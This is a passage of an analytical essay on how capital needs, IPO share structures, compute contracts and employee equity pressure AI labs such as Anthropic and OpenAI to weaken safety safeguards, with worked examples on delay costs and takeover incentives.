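Anthropic's founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors after leaving OpenAI, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company never tried to fund itself through donations. An internal memo that Amodei wrote in 2025 is the clearest record of how the need for capital changed one of the company's positions. Wired obtained the memo and published part of it that July.

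Anthropic had refused money from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, but Amodei told staff in a memo that the company would now seek investment from Gulf states. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control, but he warned that the hope of more money later could give them some influence anyway.

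Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round two months later, according to Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested in a 2026 round, according to a list of investors on the website of GIC, one of Singapore's state investors.

The change probably doesn't count as drift under the test, because refusing Gulf money was not one of Anthropic's founding commitments. The memo's reasoning is more worrying than the decision, because Anthropic could use the same argument about staying at the frontier to excuse dropping a safeguard. But Amodei wrote to his staff about the decision's downsides, which a company that had stopped caring about them would have had little reason to do.

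Gulf money turned out to be a small part of what Anthropic raised. By the time it filed its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its November share sale came to $93.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026). About $2 billion of that went to the founders, who sold 23.6 million of their shares at $83 each. Companies including Nvidia, Google and AMD, which all supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, bought another $26 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* (Hindustan Times).

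Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has raised. Its October prospectus listed its main computing contracts but left the total blank, so journalists added them up. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the total at up to $750 billion. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion, which *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) breaks down. An amended filing gave the total as $895.4 billion as of 30 September, nearly all of it for computing, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express). *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint) gives a later figure of $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

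A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, owed whether or not revenue arrives. The largest contracts in the October prospectus differ a good deal in how firmly they bind Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware's list of their terms shows:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years from delivery of each lease | No, except on default |
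| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft these minimums even if it leaves the computers idle. But about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can stop with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of future services, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*, while about $70 billion of Anthropic's own commitments were due within a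 year.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the contracts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The investor Michael Burry, a skeptic of the AI boom, calculated that revenue must grow at least 11.6 percent a month through 2027, which would nearly quadruple it each year. Revenue grew faster than that in the third quarter, by 47 percent or about 13.6 percent a month, but growth had slowed sharply from the quarter before.

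Anthropic's contract with Broadcom ties the terms of its borrowing to its revenue. Anthropic can cover some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion in notes, debt that Broadcom may later turn into shares. The interest rate is 9 percent, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. A lab that slowed its releases and fell short on revenue would therefore have to borrow on worse terms just as it needed the money.

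Safeguards can also directly reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic gives up this income when it blocks the customers but keeps earning from them while it investigates. It therefore has a financial reason to investigate slowly.

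### What a 90-day delay costs

Suppose a lab has a new model ready and its safety team asks for another 90 days of testing. The cost of waiting depends on R, the lab's revenue in the last quarter, on g, the rate at which revenue would have grown in the next quarter if the lab had released the model, and on s, the share of that growth that depends on the release:

cost of delay = R × g × s

Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, so g is about 0.467 if growth continues at the same rate. Three more assumptions keep the calculation simple. All of the growth depends on the new model, so s is 1. Existing customers stay and spend as much as before. And once the model is out, revenue catches up at once with where it would have been. Treating 90 days as one quarter, the results for Anthropic and for a lab a thousandth its size are these:

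| | Anthropic's size | A thousandth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the last quarter | $16.96 billion | $16.96 million |
| Next quarter, model released | $24.88 billion | $24.88 million |
| Next quarter, model delayed | $16.96 billion | $16.96 million |
| Cost of the delay | $7.92 billion | $7.92 million |
| Cost per day | $88 million | $88,000 |

The estimated loss is sensitive to the assumptions. If only half of the growth depended on the new model, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion. If existing customers also cut their spending by a tenth, the loss in the main example would rise by $1.7 billion. The estimate depends most on whether growth catches up after the delay. If the delay instead pushed back all later growth by one quarter, and growth stayed at 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would lose nearly $62 billion over the following year. This figure is best treated as an extreme,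 because few companies of Anthropic's size could grow that fast for a year.

These are losses of revenue, and some costs would fall too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying partners' fees and the costs of marketing and serving customers. On that basis, losing $7.92 billion of revenue would leave it at least $5.2 billion worse off, and probably more, because it would still have to pay for much of its unused computing capacity.

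Both labs lose 47 percent of a quarter's revenue, so size alone does not make caution proportionally more expensive. The larger lab is under more pressure mainly because of what it owes and who could cover its loss. Anthropic's commitments for the next year average about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than its entire quarterly revenue would be without growth. A small lab that rents computers by the month could cut its bill while it waited. It could also ask a donor for the missing $7.92 million, about a fifth of what Musk gave OpenAI. Anthropic's loss would be about 200 times Musk's gift, so only investors, lenders or its own reserves could cover it.

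Anthropic's reserves could easily cover the delay. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so the delay would use up about 6 percent of that even if the whole $7.92 billion came out of cash. A single delay would not threaten the company's survival, but repeated delays might, especially if customers left for a rival.

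The benefit of a delay can also grow with a lab's size, because a frontier lab's model can do more harm than a small lab's. A sincere board should therefore accept a higher cost for testing it. Anthropic accepted such a cost in 2026, when it postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. If that had delayed the release by 30 days, it would have cost about $2.6 billion, at $88 million a day. But a lab can sometimes make up lost time later in development, so the true cost may have been much lower.

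### Whether the founders had a choice

OpenAI's founders arguably chose the scale that made them need so much capital. In his email, Musk gave them two options, one of which was to "forget it." They could have kept a small nonprofit that studied safety and left the largest models to Google. They also had some choice about whose terms to accept, since they turned down Musk's money when it came with control. DeepMind's founders likewise chose to sell.

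The argument that labs need outside money because of their strategy is strongest for Anthropic. It had spent very little of what it had raised when it went public, and Mowshowitz calculates that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion, so it had enough money to keep running at its existing size. Even so, its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. Anthropic told investors that it makes investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

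The company defends its expansion by saying it had more customers than it could serve. It usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. Buying too little would have meant turning customers away, and perhaps falling behind in research too. But that is a reason to expand only for a lab that has already decided to compete for those customers. A lab that wanted just enough computing power to study frontier models could have sold less and signed smaller contracts, though nobody knows whether it could have stayed at the frontier for long that way.

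The managers who signed the Amazon contract in 2026 had a choice, but a director who wants to slow down in 2030 will inherit six more years of payments and will have no right to cancel unless Amazon breaks the contract. Founders could foresee much of the need for capital, so it excuses them less than they might claim, but it still puts pressure on whoever runs the lab after them.

The decisive moment for a funder may come when a lab signs its computing contracts, well before anyone proposes to weaken a safeguard. A funder could ask the lab to limit the payments it can't cancel, in proportion to the revenue its customers have contracted to pay. Anthropic's contracted revenue in September was about a fifth of what it owed over the next year. A funder could also ask the lab to negotiate the right to leave contracts early. Anthropic obtained that right from SpaceXAI with 90 days' notice, which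 is as long as a safety team might want for testing a model.

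## What investors can demand and what holds them off

A computing contract obliges a lab to keep earning money but doesn't let the supplier elect directors, as shares often do. An investor who puts billions of dollars into a lab usually wants some influence over it as well as part of its profits. The investor's influence depends on the terms of the deal, the rules for electing the board and how soon the lab will need money again.

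### How money becomes control

Investors in young companies usually pay in stages, watching what the company does before deciding whether to put in more. A lab with six months of cash left has to satisfy them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss's argument that venture capitalists could use staged funding to press a lab to give safety a lower priority. Weiss thinks technology companies with influence over AI startups could do the same to advance their own interests.

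An investor can also write a demand into the terms of a funding round. The contract might release a payment only if the lab changes its legal form by a set date, or let the investor take the money back if it doesn't. The investor then doesn't have to threaten anything, because managers know how much money the lab will lose if it misses the deadline.

*Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) examines how OpenAI and Anthropic both departed from the usual startup structure. In that structure, investors buy preferred stock, which has first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company. It often carries the right to elect a director or to block certain decisions, such as a sale.

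Anthropic's preferred investors had one seat on its board before the company listed its shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the company's charter required approval from either that director or 61 percent of all directors for certain matters listed in a secret agreement. A bare majority falls just short of that threshold on a board of five (60 percent) or seven (57 percent). A bare majority chosen by Anthropic's trust therefore could not have approved those matters without the vote of the investors' director or another director. The September 2026 version of the charter dropped the rule, though loops thinks a separate unpublished agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

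Any investor can refuse to join a lab's next funding round, even without special rights. Refusal hurts most when the lab is short of cash and has no other source of money. Anthropic had large reserves in late 2026, so it had little to fear from any one investor, but its computing commitments make it likely to need more money later. Some of that money may come from lenders, who get no votes but can set conditions. According to Khaleej Times's *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that the company would like to use debt at some point.

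Finally, the owners can sell the whole company, as DeepMind's did. Even if most of the owners care about the lab's mission, they can end up selling to a buyer they would all prefer to turn away.

### Why shareholders who care may still sell

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift explains how this can happen in a company with many small shareholders. Suppose a lab has 1,000 shareholders with one share each, and each share is worth $100. A bidder thinks the shares would be worth $120 if the lab dropped an expensive safeguard, and offers $110 for each. Every shareholder would give up $15 to prevent the harm this would do. If the bid succeeds, each of them gains $10 but loses something she values at $15, so all 1,000 would reject the bid in a vote.

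But the bidder can go to each shareholder separately and offer to buy her share on condition that more than half of the others also sell. Suppose that anyone who refuses, and then finds that the bid has succeeded, is left with a share worth $105, because the bidder now runs the company and can treat the remaining owners badly. The table shows what each choice is worth to her, after subtracting $15 wherever the lab loses its safeguard:

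| | She sells | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails whatever she does | $100 | $100 |
| The bid succeeds whatever she does | $95 | $90 |
| Her share decides the result | $95 | $100 |

Selling leaves a shareholder $5 better off if the bid would have succeeded anyway, and $5 worse off if her share decides the result. With 1,000 shareholders, her share will almost never decide it. If she puts the chance that the bid succeeds without her at 50 percent, and the chance that her share decides it at one in a thousand, selling gains her an average of $2.50 from the first possibility and loses her half a cent from the second. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds even though none of them wanted it to.

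A vote gives a different result because the shareholder loses nothing by voting no when the other votes settle the matter. She only has to consider the case where her vote decides the outcome, and in that case she prefers $100 to $95. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on choices of this kind.

The shareholders could also escape the trap if they were all sure the bid would fail, since nobody would then gain by selling. But that only works while each shareholder is confident that the others won't sell, and it stops working once enough of them start to doubt.

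The lab can drift even if nobody bids for it. Its directors can see that the shares would be worth $20 more without the safeguard, and that the difference could attract a bidder who would probably replace them. To keep their jobs, they may drop the safeguard before anyone bids.

Commercial success can strengthen this pressure. If a safeguard turns away a fixed share of customers, it costs a large lab more than a small one, so a bidder who plans to remove it can offer shareholders a larger premium. The shareholders in the example would accept a premium above $15 a share even in a vote. But they might also care more about the safeguard as the lab's models became more dangerous, and the theory doesn't predict whether the premium or their concern would grow faster.

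The theory fits OpenAI and Anthropic imperfectly, because no one can take control of either by buying shares from the public. But a similar problem arises when they raise money. An investor who refuses to back a lab because it dropped a safeguard gives up a profitable investment, and another investor takes their place. The Harvard Law Review chapter that applied the theory to the two labs concluded that amoral drift may be inevitable.

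### OpenAI's investors set a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The new investors got the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit company within two years. That December OpenAI published a plan under which the nonprofit would own shares and run charitable programmes but would no longer control the company.

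SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a shorter deadline. In the spring of 2025 it agreed to invest $30 billion, with the option of cutting that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, the two conditions put up to $16.6 billion at risk, more than OpenAI's revenue for 2025. OpenAI would probably have spent much of the $6.6 billion before investors could ask for it back.

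The investors' conditions concerned OpenAI's legal form and their returns, and did not require it to test its models less. But OpenAI's first plan to meet these conditions would have ended the nonprofit's control. Investors who care only about returns can therefore cause a lab to give up a safeguard if that is the easiest way to satisfy them.

OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank still paid its full $30 billion by the end of the year. SoftBank either cared more about uncapped returns than about who appointed the board, or wanted a stake in OpenAI too much to insist on both.

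In the recapitalisation of October 2025, the nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the ceiling on returns. In exchange, it received 26 percent of the shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Ignoring the warrant and any new share issues, suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion between them. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the old claim would bring the nonprofit nothing, while its shares are worth $130 billion. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the old claim would bring $9 trillion and the shares only $2.6 trillion. The two are equal if OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gained if OpenAI is a moderate success, and lost most if OpenAI earns an enormous part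 of the world's wealth, which is the case its founders wrote the cap for.

The nonprofit still appoints OpenAI's directors, but their duties have changed. They used to have no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explained. Now they have to weigh shareholders' financial interests in everything except safety and security. How often they must do so depends on what counts as a safety decision. Whether to release a dangerous model clearly counts, but how much computing power to give safety researchers could pass for an ordinary budget question, in which profit is a legitimate consideration.

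The main obstacle to the investors was the attorneys general, and OpenAI may try to reopen its agreement with them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. The attorneys general could refuse, but OpenAI would be asking them to weigh the conditions against a very large sum of money, part of which would belong to the Foundation.

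### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic went public without giving its new shareholders control. It has five classes of common stock, and outside investors can buy only Class A. Those shares have one vote each and together have 49.9 percent of the vote on ordinary matters. Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New share issues can't dilute that share's voting power. The founders together own only about 10 percent of the company.

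This arrangement blocks the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder who bought every Class A share, including the founders', would still have less than half of the vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. According to UA.News's *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult. The board therefore has less reason to drop a safeguard to keep a bidder away.

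Protos's *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Founder LLC decides by majority how to vote the share, so any four of the seven founders can direct it. Dario Amodei can't do so alone. If the founders fail to reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to Libnanews's *Anthropic*, so outside investors would decide the matter. The founders can't tie if all seven vote, but if one left, the other six could split evenly. A serious disagreement about safety is the kind of dispute that might cause such a split.

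The Long-Term Benefit Trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes don't count in choosing them. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but the four directors it elects could if they voted together.

The trust has the right to appoint a majority of the board but has not always had one. In an April 2026 announcement, which Kingston quotes in a forum discussion, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, loops reported. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including Amodei, who could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had lost its majority without any change in the rules, because the empty seat had not been filled.

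The seventh board seat was the only one investors had a right to fill, and the preferred investors chose Yasmin Razavi for it. Investors lost that right with the listing, even though outside investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in the initial offering. All shareholders now vote together for the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders can decide who fills all three seats.

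Amazon and Google hold much of their Anthropic stake as Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but carry votes only where the law requires it. Anthropic's suppliers and other technology companies also received Class N shares when they bought stock alongside the listing. These become voting shares only if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both companies still have influence because Anthropic depends on them for computing capacity and for access to some of its customers.

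### Who can end the trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust with a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If investors can abolish the trust whenever it costs them too much, it can resist them only when little money is at stake.

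How easily investors could override the trust therefore depends on the size of the required majority. At 55 percent, a few large investors might manage it, while at 90 percent a small group of dissenters could block them. Loops searched the Anthropic charter in force before the listing and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. Loops inferred that the power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public, and argued that Anthropic should publish it.

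Mowshowitz concluded from the fuller account of the balance of power in the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have a separate share class, join them. If that is right, the trust can still be overridden after the listing, but insiders now hold that power. Outside investors could not use it alone in any vote that follows the ordinary rules, because the founders control more than half of the votes.

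The main changes are these:

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the trust fills | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| Seats other shareholders fill | Two by common shareholders, one by preferred investors | Three, which the founders can decide |
| Founders' special vote | None | 50.1 percent on ordinary matters |
| Amazon's and Google's Class N stock | No general vote | No general vote |
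| Who can override the trust | A supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Investors have less formal control over Anthropic now than they had when it was private, which is unusual for a company that has just sold them so much stock. The founders therefore protect the lab from investors more than the trust does, and that protection depends on the founders' own commitment. Their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, although each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent.

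The trust even gives the founders some extra freedom. Because it elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. She can't choose the directors the trust elects, but her seat gives management a larger part in the board's affairs.

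The founders' special vote will end at some point. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders will then decide the three remaining seats. The board will divide into three groups, each with a three-year term, so a hostile investor would need several years to replace all of those directors. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the trust may matter much more in 20 years than it does today.

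### What a public listing adds

Shareholders in a listed company can punish it by selling their shares, even if they can't outvote anyone. Most of Anthropic's earlier investors had to wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, while the founders and other large holders had to wait up to a year. After that, investors who think the company is too cautious can sell freely.

A lower share price makes new capital more expensive. To raise $100 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 1.2 billion shares. At half that price it would need 2.4 billion, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. The founders would keep their votes but lose wealth. The share price also gives everyone a daily measure of what investors think a decision cost, which a private company's board doesn't face.

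Index funds won't apply this pressure, because they buy a stock for its membership in an index and don't sell it over a decision they dislike. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that demand from such funds would account for up to 30 percent of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026, Khaleej Times reported.

The listing also makes it easier to sue on behalf of the mission. Shareholders need 2 percent of an unlisted company's shares to bring such a suit, but only $2 million worth of a listed company's. At the offering price, 2 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. A charity could afford that, but so could an investor who thinks the directors care too little about profit, and courts would rarely overrule the board for either.

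The listing also required Anthropic to disclose its business risks to investors. In a draft of the prospectus, it warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its stock, according to The Straits Times's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The warning protects the company, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to claim they were misled when a safety decision costs them money.

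Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reported that Anthropic also listed a departure from its mission among its business risks, with competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff and very fast growth as possible causes. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the listing is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks drift is. But Anthropic describes the harm as damage to the culture behind its success, so it is presenting its mission to investors as good for business. That argument gives them no reason to keep a safeguard that costs money without helping the business.

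Disclosure may also make a lab more cautious in its public statements. Investors can sue over misleading claims in a prospectus, so lawyers have a reason to remove any promise that the company might later break. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus contains far more about Anthropic's finances than about what the company would refuse to do for profit.

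### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors don't choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit are examples. The usual criticism of guardians is that they do too little. They have no money at stake and answer to nobody, while the company needs capital, so they gradually give in.

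Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. Nobody can measure how well guardians serve a mission or replace them when they fail, so guardians may harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They know of only three companies in which guardians have had power over investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the guardians' aims: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. A foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but its aims mostly coincide with those of investors.

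Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To complete the deal, it agreed to give the subsidiary an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors would choose their colleagues and successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board was responsible for the subsidiary's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

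For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever agreed in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected that closing it would go against the social mission. If so, the board made Unilever give up a saving for the sake of the mission, as it was designed to do.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's board decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because it objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the rights he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again. In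 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business into a separate company.

Fried and Reiter show convincingly that the directors failed by their own standard. The harm to investors is harder to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, and press coverage at the time linked the fall to rising commodity costs. The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

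The case can also be read as showing that the danger comes from guardians who have enough authority to start a conflict but too little to win it. The directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the assets and the chief executive, so it could reverse their decision. With more power, they might have achieved their aim, for better or worse, and with less they might never have started the fight. Fried and Reiter's other example, the OpenAI directors' failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, also fits this reading.

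Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small basis for a general rule. They don't know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's guardians are so hard to remove, and they grant that AI, unlike ice cream, could be a major threat to humanity. A safety-minded funder might accept a much higher risk of harm to investors than Fried and Reiter would. But the funder can't dismiss the risk that guardians will harm the mission, because a badly judged intervention could leave a lab with less careful leaders.

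Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic has avoided such a crisis partly because investors could remove its guardians. They call the stockholder supermajority provision a "kill switch" and accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. They wrote in May 2026, before the founders received their special vote. If investors now need the founders' support to use the switch, the trustees are safer from investors than before, but the founders have less to fear from the trustees.

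The trust's membership also makes bold action seem unlikely. In October its four members were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Its members may still be good at noticing when managers mislead a board, which doesn't require technical knowledge of AI.

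In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers defended the supermajority provision as a check on the trustees and a protection for stockholders. They called the trust a "modest experiment" and made the required majority rise over time, because they expected to learn from experience and thought a firm commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. This answers part of the criticism, since investors could correct an early mistake and the trust would become harder to remove as the stakes grew. But the required majority rises on a timetable, and Anthropic's value has grown faster than almost anyone expected in 2023.

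In 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the turmoil at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and Israel, then the company's general counsel, assured them that it couldn't. That was good news for people who feared losing their money, but less reassuring for a funder counting on the trust to act against investors in an emergency.

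## How employees' equity changes what a lab can do

After OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of its staff threatened to leave, and the directors reinstated him within five days. Neither the investors nor the employees had a vote, but the employees owned a stake in the company's future profits, and OpenAI could not operate without them.

### How equity pay works

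A young company usually has little cash, and banks rarely lend to it because it may fail. So it pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in any future profits. An employee receives a grant of shares, or of options to buy shares at a fixed price. The grant vests, meaning the employee earns it gradually, over several years, often four. Someone who leaves early normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

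Suppose an engineer joined OpenAI when it was worth $29 billion, with a $1 million grant that vested evenly over four years. Resigning on her first day would have cost her at most $1 million. A year later OpenAI was worth $80 billion, and if no new shares had diluted her stake, the grant was worth about $2.8 million. Three quarters of it had not yet vested, so OpenAI's success had roughly doubled the cost of resigning, to about $2.1 million, with no change to her contract.

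Both valuations are real figures from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, which compares a February 2024 sale of employees' shares with OpenAI's valuation the year before. The chapter calls the increase "nearly 300%", but the equity became about 2.8 times as valuable, which is an increase of 176 percent.

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an outside investor offers to buy shares from staff at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 offer in which Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The company decides when to hold a tender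 offer and who can take part, so employees need its cooperation to sell.

If a safety decision lowers the share price, employees lose money along with investors. The table shows what a 10 percent fall would cost someone whose stake was worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation. The last row uses OpenAI's reported November 2026 valuation and is not adjusted for dilution, which would make the real figures considerably lower.

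| OpenAI's valuation | Value of the stake | Loss from a 10 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| $29 billion | $1 million | $100,000 |
| $80 billion | $2.8 million | $276,000 |
| $1.25 trillion | $43 million | $4.3 million |

The loss in dollars overstates how much the pressure grows, because $4.3 million matters less to someone with $43 million than to most people. If the employee also had $500,000 in savings, the fall would cost her 6.7 percent of her wealth at the lowest valuation and 9.9 percent at the highest. The percentage rises as equity becomes a larger share of her wealth, but it can't exceed 10. She could also sell some shares in a tender offer, which would make it easier for her to accept a fall in the price or to resign.

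### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both labs expected shareholders to threaten their missions, so they gave shareholders little power over their boards. But they also gave large profit stakes to their employees and to the technology companies that supplied their computing. The chapter calls both groups superstakeholders. They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the lab by withdrawing their labour or computing.

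Equity changes which risks an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a lab can choose between a cautious plan that will certainly make it worth $100 billion and a reckless one with an even chance of making it worth $300 billion or bankrupting it. An employee paid only a salary earns the same at $100 billion as at $300 billion, and would lose her job in a bankruptcy, so she prefers caution. An employee who also owns a thousandth of a percent of the lab would have $1 million under the cautious plan and an average of $1.5 million under the reckless one. Losing her job might still worry her in most industries, but other AI companies would quickly hire a skilled AI developer.

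Suppliers that own shares in a lab have a similar mix of interests. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

The argument is stronger on why employees have power than on how they will use it. A lab with hundreds of engineers can manage without any one of them, so their power depends on many people acting together. A workforce that cared more about safety than about its shares could threaten to walk out over a reckless release, and the board would find that threat just as hard to resist. So whether success makes staff push toward drift depends on what they want, and the chapter's main evidence on that is the attempt to remove Altman.

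### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had no seat, despite its large investment.

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day.

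Employees had been about to sell shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that after the dismissal, investors began pulling out of the sale and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees who had expected to become millionaires within weeks now might get nothing.

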